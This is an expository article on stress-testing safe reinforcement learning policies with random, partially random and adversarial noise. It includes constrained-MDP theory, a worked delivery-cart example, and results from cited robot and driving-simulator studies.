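# Testing safe reinforcement learning policies with random and adversarial noise

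## Safety constraints and the kinds of noise used to test them

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error: the program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures some harm, and sets a limit on it. Engineers usually train the program in a simulator, where collisions do no damage, and then deploy it elsewhere. Perturbation testing comes between training and deployment. The tester disturbs the trained program's simulated world with increasing amounts of noise and records whether the cost stays under its limit. The noise may come from a random number generator or from an attacker, a search procedure that looks for the most damaging disturbance.

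### The constrained problem

A robot vacuum cleaner's *state* at any moment consists of its position, heading and battery charge, and the patches of floor that are still dirty. Its *policy* is the learned rule that picks an action in each state, here a speed for each wheel. The *dynamics* describe how the current state and action lead to the next state, usually as probabilities because the wheels sometimes slip. Suppose the robot receives one point of reward for each square metre it cleans and one point of *cost* for each bump into the furniture. Each cleaning run is an *episode*, and if the owner tolerates an average of five bumps per episode, the *budget* is five.

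The mathematical form of this problem is the constrained Markov decision process, on which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, build their account of the field. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. The task is to find

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_{\pi,P}\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_{\pi,P}\le d,$$

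where

$$V_{\pi,P}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad C_{\pi,P}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $P$ the dynamics, $s_t$ and $a_t$ the state and action at step $t$, and $T$ the number of steps in an episode. The functions $r$ and $c$ give the reward and cost of a single step, $d$ is the budget, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all random outcomes. Many papers also multiply the reward and cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that later steps count for less. The *overshoot* is $C_{\pi,P}-d$, and the policy breaks its constraint when this is positive. Some studies combine reward and overshoot into a single score, the penalised return.

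The constraint applies to the average cost per episode, so individual episodes can exceed it. A robot vacuum that hits nothing on nine runs and hits the furniture fifty times on the tenth averages five hits per run, which meets a budget of five. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts unsafe episodes, meaning those whose own total cost exceeds the budget. It trained policies for simulated robots with a cost limit of 25 and tested them against a looser budget of 100. Policies trained with one algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, still exceeded 100 in 3.7% of 10,000 noise-free episodes with a simulated car, and in 79.7% with a four-legged robot. Each figure comes from a single training run, so it may say little about the algorithm in general. But the results show that training against a limit does not ensure that a policy stays within it, even in the simulator where it was trained,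 so a noise test would be hard to interpret without a noise-free baseline.

### Why a policy can keep its budget in training and break it in use

Optimisation itself causes part of the trouble. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) call a safe learning problem *tempting* when some policy that exceeds the cost limit earns more reward than the best policy within it. They prove that the optimal policy of a tempting problem has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit.

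Mixing two policies can turn any room left under the safety limit into extra reward, so the best policy reaches the limit exactly. For example, a robot vacuum might clean 60 square metres with 3 bumps per run under a careful policy, and 80 square metres with 11 bumps under a hasty one. If it chooses between them at random before each run, using the hasty policy one time in four, it averages 65 square metres and 5 bumps. The theorem requires a class of policies that includes such random mixtures, and it holds on average, not for each run.

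Practical training pushes in the same direction. Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, uses the common Lagrangian method, in which the policy maximises

$$V_{\pi,P}-\lambda\,(C_{\pi,P}-d).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily the algorithm penalizes cost. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the policy's cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under. For example, as long as a robot vacuum stays under its limit on bumps, the penalty for each bump keeps falling, and faster, rougher driving starts to score better. In practice, training ends with the policy's cost near the limit at best, and sometimes above it.

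A policy with no slack can break its safety limit when the real world differs slightly from the simulator. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, list friction, mass, actuator response and contact between bodies among the usual mismatches. If the real parquet is slicker than the simulated one, the same vacuum might average seven bumps, two over its limit, with no change to its policy. Transfer sometimes succeeds, as in *SPiDR* (2025), where policies trained only in simulation met their constraints on two real robotic platforms. But it is hard to know beforehand whether a policy will transfer safely. Tangri and Calliess (2026) write in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* that the decision to deploy currently rests on unquantified judgement or on trials of the policy whose safety is in doubt.

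### The uncertainty set and the robust problem

One response is to train the policy for many possible dynamics at once. The *nominal model*, written $\hat P$, is the unperturbed dynamics that the policy learns on or around. The *uncertainty set*, written $\mathcal{U}$, is a collection of dynamics that the policy must withstand. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the theory, interprets this set as all the transition probabilities that remain plausible given the data.

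Two shapes recur. Bossens allows any dynamics within a set L1 distance of the nominal model, which means that the absolute changes in the probabilities of the possible next states may add up to no more than a radius $\alpha$. If the vacuum's left turn nominally succeeds 90% of the time and slips 10% of the time, a radius of 0.2 lets the chance of a slip rise to 20%: one probability falls by 0.1 and the other rises by 0.1. He sets the radius from data,

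$$\alpha(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(s,a)}\ln\frac{2^{S}SA}{\delta}},$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the data contain action $a$ in state $s$, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $1-\delta$ is the chosen confidence that the set contains the true dynamics. Four times the data halves the radius. The *contamination* set, which *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) includes, is simpler: it contains every mixture $(1-R)\hat P+Rq$, where $q$ can be any distribution over next states. With $R=0.05$, the nominal model keeps 95% of the probability and the other 5% can go anywhere, including straight into a table leg.

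The robust constrained problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}} V_{\pi,P}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{U}} C_{\pi,P}\le d.$$

The inner minimum is the policy's lowest return under any dynamics in the set. The maximum is the most harm the policy does under any of those dynamics, and that harm must stay within the budget.

Papers define the worst-case dynamics differently, and the difference matters for safety. Bossens's formal statement takes the dynamics with the lowest reward and checks the cost under those same dynamics, though he notes that one can use the dynamics with the highest cost instead. These can be different dynamics. If the vacuum's wheels spin in place, for example, it cleans nothing but also hits nothing, so checking the cost there would pass a dangerous policy. Bossens himself proposes searching for the dynamics that are worst for the combined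 Lagrangian score, and *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) extends that idea to several constraints. The formula above is the strictest about harm because it maximizes the cost separately.

The size of the uncertainty set is also a compromise. Schott and colleagues warn that training with an extremely large set ends in a trivial policy that picks actions uniformly at random. With a small set, a policy can fully satisfy the robust constraint and still fail in an environment just outside the set. Most of the theory assumes *rectangular* sets, in which the worst case can vary independently for each state and action. This assumption makes the computation tractable, but it also admits odd environments, such as one where the floor is slippery beside every chair leg and nowhere else.

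### Where noise enters

A tester can disturb the loop between policy and world in four places.

| Entry point | Example for the vacuum | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Action | A motor turns faster than the command | $\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{\tilde a} q(\tilde a\mid a)\,P(s'\mid s,\tilde a)$ |
| Next state | A cat shoves the robot after it moves | $\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{u} P(u\mid s,a)\,m(s'\mid u)$ |
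| Physical parameter | A full dustbin makes the robot heavier | $P_{\xi}$ replaces $P_{\xi_0}$ |
| Sensor reading | Dust on the range finder adds 3 cm | $P$ stays the same; the policy acts on $\tilde s$ in place of $s$ |

In the table, $q$ is the probability that command $a$ is executed as $\tilde a$, $m$ is the probability that a push moves the robot from $u$ to $s'$, and $\xi$ stands for physical parameters such as mass and friction, with $\xi_0$ their value in training. The dynamics map the current state and the *chosen* action to the next state. Noise on actions, next states or physical parameters changes this mapping, because the same choice in the same state then leads to different outcomes. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly treats action noise as an environment perturbation.

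Sensor noise corrupts the policy's input but doesn't change the environment's true state or dynamics. The vacuum is where it was, and the floor is as slippery as before. Schott and colleagues point out that such an error affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the policy's decision, whereas a change to the dynamics can alter the next state even when the decision is the same. Training against an uncertainty set of dynamics therefore does not by itself protect a policy from faulty sensors.

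In GS and colleagues' tests, where the noise entered mattered more than how much was added. They scaled the noise to the range of each signal. The PPO-Lagrangian car went over its budget in 3.7% of episodes without noise, about 4% with Gaussian noise of 0.10 on its actions, and 18.5% with noise of 0.05 on its sensor readings. An older study, *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022), likewise found agents more susceptible to disturbances in observations and dynamics than in actions. Sensor noise does not always put more episodes over budget, though. When GS and colleagues added the same sensor noise to a car trained without any constraint, task failures rose from none to 70%, but the share of episodes over budget fell from 19.5% to 14.6%, possibly because a car that has lost its way spends less time near the hazards.

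### Fully random noise, partially random noise and attacks

With *fully random noise*, the tester draws each perturbation without regard to the state, the policy or the constraint, for example by adding a Gaussian error to the wheel speeds at every step. With *partially random noise*, the tester fixes one part of the perturbation (its place, direction or frequency) and leaves the rest to chance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses action noise with a standard deviation of half the action range and varies only the probability that the noise is applied. In one of Bossens's grid-world tests, moves fail at random, but a failure sends the agent in a direction the designer chose beforehand.

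Neither label is standard. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than sixty tasks, sorts disturbances into random, adversarial, internal (a change in the robot's own body) and external (a change in its surroundings), and treats frequency as a separate setting. It has no category for partially random noise. The nearest established term is *semi-random* noise, from image classification. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) uses it for noise produced by picking a random subspace of the possible directions and then searching that subspace for the worst perturbation. This term is narrower, since the designed part of a partially random test need not be the worst available. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) studies another hybrid, in which an adversary's action replaces the chosen one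 with probability $\alpha$, so the adversary controls the replacement action but not when it is used.

An attack chooses its perturbation deliberately, so the only randomness left is the environment's own. Let $\delta$ be a perturbation and $\Delta$ the set of all perturbations up to a fixed size. A *constraint-aware attack* searches $\Delta$ for the $\delta$ that maximises the expected cost, while a *reward attack* searches for the one that minimises the expected reward. A reward attack may succeed by stalling the vacuum in the hall, where it is safe, and Liu and colleagues find that such attacks are not always effective against safe policies. They also built an attacker that *raises* the reward by luring the policy into tempting behaviour, which by definition exceeds the cost budget.

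Random noise and constraint-aware attacks therefore estimate different quantities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim D}\big[C_{\pi}(\delta)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\delta\in\Delta} C_{\pi}(\delta),$$

where $C_\pi(\delta)$ is the policy's expected cost under perturbation $\delta$. A random test gives an average over a distribution $D$, and an attack aims at a maximum over the set $\Delta$. Partially random noise gives an average too, over whatever the tester left to chance. If $D$ never goes outside $\Delta$, the average cannot exceed the maximum. Gaussian noise has no largest value, however, so a standard deviation of 0.1 and a maximum of 0.1 are not the same *noise scale*, and a comparison between them needs the units.

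Random tests also differ from attacks in that ordinary statistics can bound their error. One of GS and colleagues' policies for the four-legged robot never broke its budget in 10,000 noise-free episodes, so they could put an upper bound of 0.04% on its true violation rate under those conditions. An attack offers no such bound, because a search that finds nothing may just have been a poor search. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) ran several reward attacks on the sensor readings of a simulated one-legged hopper, all with the same maximum perturbation. The policy earned 3,081 points undisturbed, 2,923 under random noise, 2,035 under one attack and 79 under the strongest.

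## A worked example: the same noise budget used at random and by an attacker

The gap between an average and a maximum is easiest to see in a system small enough to solve by hand. The example below is constructed, and its numbers are calculated rather than measured on a real vehicle.

A delivery cart follows a painted line, and a kerb runs one metre to the right of it. Let $x(t)$ be the cart's deviation from the line at step $t$, in metres, with positive values towards the kerb. At each step the controller removes a tenth of the deviation, and then something pushes the cart sideways:

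$$x(t+1)=0.9\,x(t)+w(t),\qquad x(0)=0,\qquad x(t)\le 1.$$

Every push $w(t)$ has the same size $e$, in metres. It points towards the kerb with probability $q$ and away from it otherwise, independently of earlier pushes. With $q=0.5$ both directions are equally likely, so the noise is fully random. With $q=0.75$ the noise is partially random and biased towards the kerb. With $q=1$ every push goes towards the kerb, which is the constraint-aware attack. All three cases use the same noise scale $e$, so any difference in the outcome comes from the direction of the pushes.

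### Mean, spread and reach

Writing the rule out step by step shows what each push contributes:

$$x(t)=w(t-1)+0.9\,w(t-2)+0.81\,w(t-3)+\dots$$

The latest push counts in full, and its weight then shrinks by 10% with each step. A push from ten steps earlier still counts for 35% of its size.

The average push is $qe-(1-q)e=(2q-1)e$. In the long run the mean deviation $m$ no longer changes from one step to the next, so $m=0.9m+(2q-1)e$, which gives

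$$m=\frac{(2q-1)\,e}{1-0.9}.$$

The spread follows in the same way. A single push has variance $e^2-(2q-1)^2e^2=4q(1-q)e^2$. Multiplying the deviation by 0.9 multiplies its variance by 0.81, and the variances of independent pushes add, so the long-run variance $v$ satisfies $v=0.81v+4q(1-q)e^2$. The standard deviation is therefore

$$\sqrt v=\frac{2\sqrt{q(1-q)}\;e}{\sqrt{1-0.81}}.$$

For the attack there is no spread, only a sum of shrinking terms:

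$$x(t)=e\,(1+0.9+\dots+0.9^{\,t-1})=\frac{e\,(1-0.9^{\,t})}{1-0.9}.$$

This approaches $10e$ but never reaches it. Since all the weights are positive, no other sequence of pushes of size $e$ can move the cart further right. The attacker only has to know which side the kerb is on, so no search is needed.

| Push size $e$ | Fully random: mean ± standard deviation | Distance to limit | Partially random: mean ± standard deviation | Distance to limit | Attack: furthest reach | Attack first over the limit |
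|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 ± 0.11 | 8.7 s.d. | 0.25 ± 0.10 | 7.5 s.d. | 0.5 | never |
| 0.12 | 0 ± 0.28 | 3.6 s.d. | 0.60 ± 0.24 | 1.7 s.d. | 1.2 | step 18 |
| 0.20 | 0 ± 0.46 | 2.2 s.d. | 1.00 ± 0.40 | 0 s.d. | 2.0 | step 7 |

At $e=0.05$ the cart is safe from everyone. No sequence of pushes, lucky or malicious, can move it past 0.5 metres.

Under fully random noise, the kerb lies 3.6 standard deviations from the cart's mean position, and the cart hardly ever reaches it. Under the attack, the cart goes over the kerb at step 18 every time, having stopped about a tenth of a millimetre short after 17 pushes. The partially random pushes in the middle row spread the cart's position slightly less than fully random ones do, but they are dangerous because they move the mean 60 centimetres towards the kerb.

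At $e=0.20$, even coin-toss noise puts the cart over the limit on about 1.3% of steps. Partially random noise puts the cart's mean exactly on the limit, so the cart spends roughly half its time beyond it. The attack needs seven steps to push the cart over the limit.

### Random pushes cancel and directed pushes add up

Suppose that the last $n$ pushes all counted equally and older ones not at all. An attacker would move the cart by $ne$. Pushes chosen by coin toss would move it by zero on average, with a standard deviation of only $\sqrt n\,e$, because pushes to the left would cancel most pushes to the right. The attacker would therefore move the cart by $\sqrt n$ times the standard deviation of the random movement. With 100 pushes, the attacker would move it by $100e$, while the standard deviation would be $10e$.

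The effect of each push on the cart fades gradually, which makes the gap between random noise and an attack smaller. The cart's attack gain, the furthest it can move per unit of push, is $1/(1-0.9)=10$. Its random gain, the standard deviation per unit of push, is $1/\sqrt{1-0.81}\approx 2.29$. The ratio is $\sqrt{19}\approx 4.4$, the same as for 19 equal pushes.

Control engineers call the random gain the $\mathcal H_2$ norm. Its square, as *A Frequency Domain Approach to Bounding Riccati Equation Perturbations* (2026) explains, gives the steady-state mean-square output of a stable system under random noise. They call the attack gain the $\mathcal L_1$ norm, which *System Level Synthesis* (2019) defines as the worst-case gain when the only restriction on the disturbance is its maximum size at each step. Designing for a small $\mathcal H_2$ norm optimises against random noise, so it is reasonable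 for disturbances such as wind but a poor choice against sabotage.

Random noise can produce the attack by accident. The chance that 18 coin tosses in a row all point towards the kerb is one in 262,144. A few other sequences also cross the limit at $e=0.12$, because a push away from the kerb has little effect if it came early in the sequence. Together, these sequences put the cart over the limit on about one step in 100,000. A tester who runs 100 episodes of 100 steps each at this scale has a more than 90% chance of seeing no violation, so a clean record of that length cannot rule out so rare an event.

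The result can also be expressed in terms of a cost budget, with each step beyond the kerb counting as one point. Once the cart has settled into its long-run behaviour at $e=0.12$, it averages about 0.001 points per 100 steps under fully random noise, about 3 under partially random noise and 100 under the attack. If the budget is one point per 100 steps, the cart stays far below it under fully random noise but exceeds it in the other two tests.

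### The threshold scale

The attack can cross the limit only if its furthest reach, $10e$, exceeds 1, so the threshold is $e=0.1$. At or below this threshold, the cart stays safe under any sequence of pushes. Above it, safety depends on whether the pushes are random or chosen by an attacker.

*How scaling of the disturbance set affects robust positively invariant sets* studies this transition for linear systems in general. A robust positively invariant set is a region the system cannot leave once inside, whatever disturbances of the allowed size occur. For the cart at $e=0.05$, the stretch from −0.5 to 0.5 metres is such a region. The paper finds that as the disturbances grow, such sets stop existing at a single critical scaling factor.

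A formula for the critical scale comes from Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*. They ask when no controller at all can keep a linear system within its limits, given that the controller sees the present state but not the coming disturbance. For one dimension, a limit at distance $L$, a correction factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and a small reserve of control $u$ that the controller can still add at each step, their threshold comes to

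$$e^*=(1-\lambda)L+u.$$

The cart has $\lambda=0.9$, $L=1$ and no reserve of control, so its threshold is 0.1. If its wheels could steer back by another 5 centimetres per step, the threshold would rise to 0.15. For a vehicle that drifts further off course when left alone ($\lambda>1$), the threshold depends only on the reserve of control and not on the distance $L$, so moving the kerb further away would only delay the vehicle reaching it.

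Their version for a fixed number of steps matters to anyone who tests in short episodes. With no reserve, an attack of $k$ pushes needs a scale above

$$e^*_k=\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\lambda^{k}}\,L.$$

For ten-step episodes this is 0.154, so at $e=0.12$ the cart would pass the test even against a perfect attacker. The episode ends before the pushes can accumulate enough to make the cart unsafe.

A random test has no comparable jump at the threshold. At $e=0.105$, just above it, coin-toss noise pushes the cart over the limit on about three steps in a billion, and the rate then rises smoothly with $e$. A tester who watches for the first violation will estimate a threshold well above 0.1, and the estimate will depend on how long the test runs.

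The threshold also exists only because the pushes have a maximum size. Gaussian pushes with a standard deviation of 0.12 metres would give the cart the same long-run spread as the coin tosses, but they would put it over the limit about fourteen times as often, on roughly one step in 7,000, because some of them would be much larger than 0.12 metres. Gaussian noise of any scale can cause a crossing, so the useful question is how often it happens.

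### Stronger correction narrows the gap

If the controller instead removes half the deviation at each step, 0.5 replaces 0.9. The attack's reach falls from $10e$ to $2e$, and the threshold rises fivefold to $e=0.5$. The random gain falls only by about half, from 2.29 to 1.15. The attack's reach is now 1.7 times the standard deviation of the deviation caused by random noise, down from 4.4 times. This is the same ratio as for three equal pushes.

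This case has an exact solution. The sum of coin tosses with weights $1,\lambda,\lambda^2,\dots$ is called a Bernoulli convolution, and *Recent progress on Bernoulli convolutions* (2016) notes that at $\lambda=0.5$ it is spread evenly between −2 and 2. Take $e=0.6$, which is 20% above the new threshold, just as 0.12 was 20% above the old one. The cart's long-run deviation is then equally likely to lie anywhere between −1.2 and 1.2, and it exceeds 1 on one step in twelve, compared with one in 100,000 for the weaker controller.

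The attacker crosses the safety limit in three steps here, and three coin tosses produce the same run one time in eight. Random testing is therefore a fair substitute for an attack when small errors fade quickly, but a poor one when they persist, as they do in a loosely controlled vehicle or a slow chemical process.

### What the example leaves out

A learned policy is a neural network, so a factor of 0.9 can't be read directly from it, and the threshold has to be found by searching. In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest change in a system's parameters that makes a trained controller break a safety rule. One of their six systems, a simulated car, closely resembles the cart. The car must drive between two boundaries and stay under a speed limit while the tester alters how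 strongly it responds to steering and speed commands. The upper layer of their search proposes a change, and the lower layer looks for the worst trajectory under that change.

For the car, a conventional one-layer search found a violation at a distance of 0.191 from the normal parameters, on a normalised scale. The two-layer search found one at 0.161, and at 0.156 with an added heuristic. On a simulated lunar lander, the one-layer search found no violation, while the two-layer search found one at 0.026. Each number is only an upper bound on the true threshold, so a better search may lower it. There may also be no single threshold. Zhang and colleagues point out that the set of tolerable changes can have any shape and may contain gaps, so a policy might survive a large change and fail under a smaller one. This cannot happen with the cart, because doubling every push doubles its deviation.

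An attacker has more options in a system with several dimensions, but the deviation it can cause may still be bounded. For linear systems whose dynamics may switch from step to step, *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) proves that the deviation never exceeds $c\bar w/(1-\rho)$. Here $\bar w$ is the largest disturbance, $\rho$ is the rate at which deviations fade, and $c\ge1$ is a constant that allows for temporary growth. With $c=1$, $\rho=0.9$ and $\bar w=e$, this gives the cart's bound of $10e$. Random noise is less likely to push the system towards the kerb as the number of dimensions grows, because most directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular to the one that leads there.

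Image classifiers show how large the effect can be. According to *Robustness of classifiers*, random noise must be about $\sqrt d$ times as large as the worst-case perturbation to change the label that a linear classifier gives to an input with $d$ numbers. An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about 10 times as large as the worst case, whatever $d$ is. An earlier paper, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), calculated that a linear classifier with 2,500 dimensions tolerates at least 15 times as much random noise as adversarial noise. These results concern a single decision. A policy makes many in a row, so an attacker can gain both from choosing the noise's direction at each step and from choosing how it varies over time.

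The worst pushes for the cart were easy to find. In a realistic simulator, the attacker's best push depends on the state, and the harm may appear only many steps later, so the attacker has to learn which pushes to use. Direct sampling is a weak alternative. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that it rarely produces a collision when the planner is reliable, because such a planner fails only on a small and unlikely set of disturbances. Adaptive stress testing, described in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), trains a reinforcement learning agent to pick the disturbances and rewards it for finding the *most probable* failure. For the cart under coin tosses at $e=0.12$, that would be the shortest run that crosses the limit, which is 18 pushes towards the kerb. The formula gives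 this answer at once, whereas a learning attacker has to find it by trial and error and may stop at a weaker attack.

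## Noise added to a policy's actions

Actions are the easiest part of the loop between a policy and its environment for a tester to disturb. At each step the policy sends the simulator a short list of numbers, such as two wheel speeds, and the tester alters them before the simulator receives them. This takes a line or two of code and works with any simulator, even one whose physics the tester cannot edit. Actions also have known limits, so the tester can state the noise scale as a fraction of the allowed range.

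### Mismatches that action noise cannot imitate

Action noise only replaces one command with another, so it can only produce outcomes that the robot could have produced itself. A robot vacuum with two fixed wheels cannot drive itself sideways, so wheel noise cannot reproduce the effect of a cat pushing it sideways. If the policy already commands full speed, noise can only slow the robot down, whereas a sloping floor could speed it up.

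Noise also differs from most real mismatches in its pattern over time. Suppose that the delivery cart from the worked example has worn steering and removes only 5% of its deviation at each step instead of 10%:

$$x(t+1)=0.95\,x(t)+w(t)=0.9\,x(t)+\big[w(t)+0.05\,x(t)\big].$$

The wear has the same effect as an extra push of $0.05\,x(t)$, which always points away from the line and grows as the cart drifts further from it. This doubles the furthest the pushes $w(t)$ can move the cart, from $10e$ to $20e$, and halves the safe threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 metres. Fully random noise does not depend on the state, so it does not consistently push the cart away from the line.

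*Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) justifies training with action noise by arguing that changes in mass or friction act like additional disturbances. The cart's equation supports this, but it also shows that these disturbances are systematic. An attacker that sees the state could choose pushes that follow the same pattern, so adversarial action noise covers more of these mismatches than random noise does, although it still cannot move the vacuum sideways.

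### Training with noise and testing with noise

Action noise has two uses that are easy to confuse: testing and training. In a test of a *frozen* policy, which no longer changes after training, the tester measures how much harm the policy does as the noise grows. In training with noise, the learning algorithm is still adjusting the policy, so the policy can adapt to the noise.

In the cart example, an attack with pushes of 0.12 metres sends the cart over the kerb when its policy is frozen. A policy trained under those pushes might learn to correct the cart's deviation strongly enough to withstand them all, but it would be a new controller, and its success would not change the fact that the original fails under the attack.

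Retraining can also make noise look more harmful to a finished policy than it is. Noise may slow learning, and a robot that takes longer to learn to walk falls more often during training. If the experimenter counts every fall during training, the total mixes falls from early attempts with falls by the final policy.

### Random and adversarial driving errors

An early experiment with a simulated car varied the noise in training and the noise in testing separately. Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to drive round a speedway in TORCS, a racing simulator. Each policy saw camera images and chose among nine combinations of steering and speed. Its reward at each step was

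$$r=\begin{cases}-2.5 & \text{if the car is stuck or damaged,}\\[2pt] 0.025\,v\,\big(\cos\theta-|\sin\theta|-2p/w\big) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\theta$ the angle between the car's motion and the road, $p$ the distance from the centre of the road and $w$ the road's width.

In the perturbed tests, a second agent took full control for one action after every ten actions of the policy. In one test, that action was random, but its timing was fixed, so the noise was only partially random. In the other test, a trained adversary chose the action. The adversary learned to minimise the driving reward, which makes it a reward attack, but crashing the car was a good way to lower the reward because one crash cancels the reward from many steps of ordinary driving.

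The simplest of the six policies was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The other five used an ensemble of ten such estimates. Some ensembles trained without perturbation, and others were exposed to random or adversarial actions from step 550,000, by which time they could already drive. Two of the ensembles had a risk term, which subtracts a tenth of the variance among the ten estimates from an action's value, so the policy avoids actions on which the estimates disagree. The adversary that trained against a risk-averse policy had the opposite term, so it favored those actions.

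The table gives the average catastrophe reward per episode, where zero would mean no catastrophes.

| Policy | No perturbation | Random action | Adversary's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single DQN | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble, random training | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ensemble, adversarial training | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ensemble, random training, risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
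| Ensemble, adversarial training, risk term | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Dividing by −2.5 gives the number of catastrophe penalties per episode, which is 1.6 for the single DQN under the adversary and 0.04 for the policy in the last row. Five of the six policies did worse against the adversary than under random actions. Pan and colleagues' explanation is similar to the one for the cart. Forcing a crash takes many deliberate actions in one direction, and random actions keep changing direction. In their example run, the adversary steered a DQN car to the right until it hit the wall.

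The random test could also mislead anyone worried about an attacker, because it ranked two policies in the opposite order from the adversarial test. Under random actions, the risk-averse ensemble with random training scored −0.4, slightly better than the −0.5 of the ensemble with adversarial training and no risk term. Against the adversary, the risk-averse ensemble scored −2.0 and the other scored −1.0. Without the risk term, adversarial training was better than random training even as preparation for random actions. It raised the score to −0.5, while random training left it at −1.0, about the same as the untreated ensemble.

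Pan and colleagues measured catastrophe as part of the reward and set no cost budget, so none of the six policies passes or fails. If a budget were chosen afterwards, the number of policies that met it could depend on the test. With a limit of 0.2 catastrophe penalties per episode, which corresponds to a score of −0.5, four would pass without perturbation, three under random actions and only one against the adversary.

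These comparisons have weak statistical support. The paper doesn't report how many training runs there were or how much their results varied, and its scores are averages of *best* results, which may make every policy look better than it is. The gap between −0.4 and −0.5 could easily be chance. The gap between −2.0 and −0.1 is less likely to be, though a stronger adversary might still make the best car crash.

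### Guides trained with action noise and tested in changed environments

Zubia and colleagues use a cost budget, and they add noise to actions only for training. An earlier version of their paper, *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2024), has the same cost results.

The *guide* is a policy trained only to move around a simulated environment without doing harm. It receives no task reward, so it gets a bonus for distance covered to keep it from standing still. It later supervises a *student*, which learns a real task in an environment with different dynamics. The robot is a small vehicle with a throttle and steering. The first environment contains one fixed hazard and has a budget of 5. The second has five hazards that move between epochs (training rounds of 2,000 steps) and a budget of 8. The third has eight hazards, eight movable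 vases, and a budget of 25.

During training, the guide's action is blended with a disturbance:

$$\tilde a=(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{guide}}+\alpha\,a_{\text{disturbance}}.$$

The disturbance is Gaussian noise in one version and comes from an adversary in another. The adversary learns to maximise the total cost, so its attack is constraint-aware. The weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0.06 to 0.35. A third method, entropy maximisation, gives the guide a bonus for keeping its choices varied and adds no disturbance.

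Zubia and colleagues then removed the noise and varied the robot's mass and friction instead. They set each to eight values between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal and measured the guide's expected cost in all 64 combinations. The table shows the highest of these costs.

| Weight $\alpha$ | Env. 1, random | Env. 1, adversarial | Env. 2, random | Env. 2, adversarial | Env. 3, random | Env. 3, adversarial |
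|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805.1 | 805.1 | 862.6 | 862.6 | 536.9 | 536.9 |
| 0.06 | 843.2 | 880.4 | 353.3 | 769.5 | 635.0 | 219.7 |
| 0.12 | 873.5 | 840.0 | 842.8 | 626.6 | 89.7 | 338.1 |
| 0.17 | 780.8 | 484.0 | 692.8 | 713.9 | 725.0 | 166.4 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 790.7 | 91.3 | 773.0 | 286.2 | 459.9 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 38.5 | 95.7 | 233.8 | 859.0 | 699.5 |
| 0.35 | 134.5 | 742.5 | 271.6 | 211.4 | 833.6 | 255.3 |

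Training with disturbances lowered the guide's worst-case cost in 27 of 36 cases, compared with the undisturbed guide in the same environment. Random noise produced the best guide in each of the three environments, but adversarial noise helped more often, in 15 of 18 cases compared with 12 of 18 for random noise. Entropy maximisation helped little by comparison. With a bonus weight of 0.001, the worst-case cost rose from 147.4 to 594.2 in the first environment, fell from 668.7 to 551.1 in the second and barely changed in the third. At weights of 0.1 and above, the guide failed to learn a proper policy.

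Only two of the 36 disturbed guides stayed within the cost budget at every combination of mass and friction. Both were trained with random noise in the first environment. In the second and third environments, no guide met the budget even on average over the 64 combinations. The lowest average cost was 18.1 in the second environment, against a budget of 8, and 34.2 in the third, against a budget of 25.

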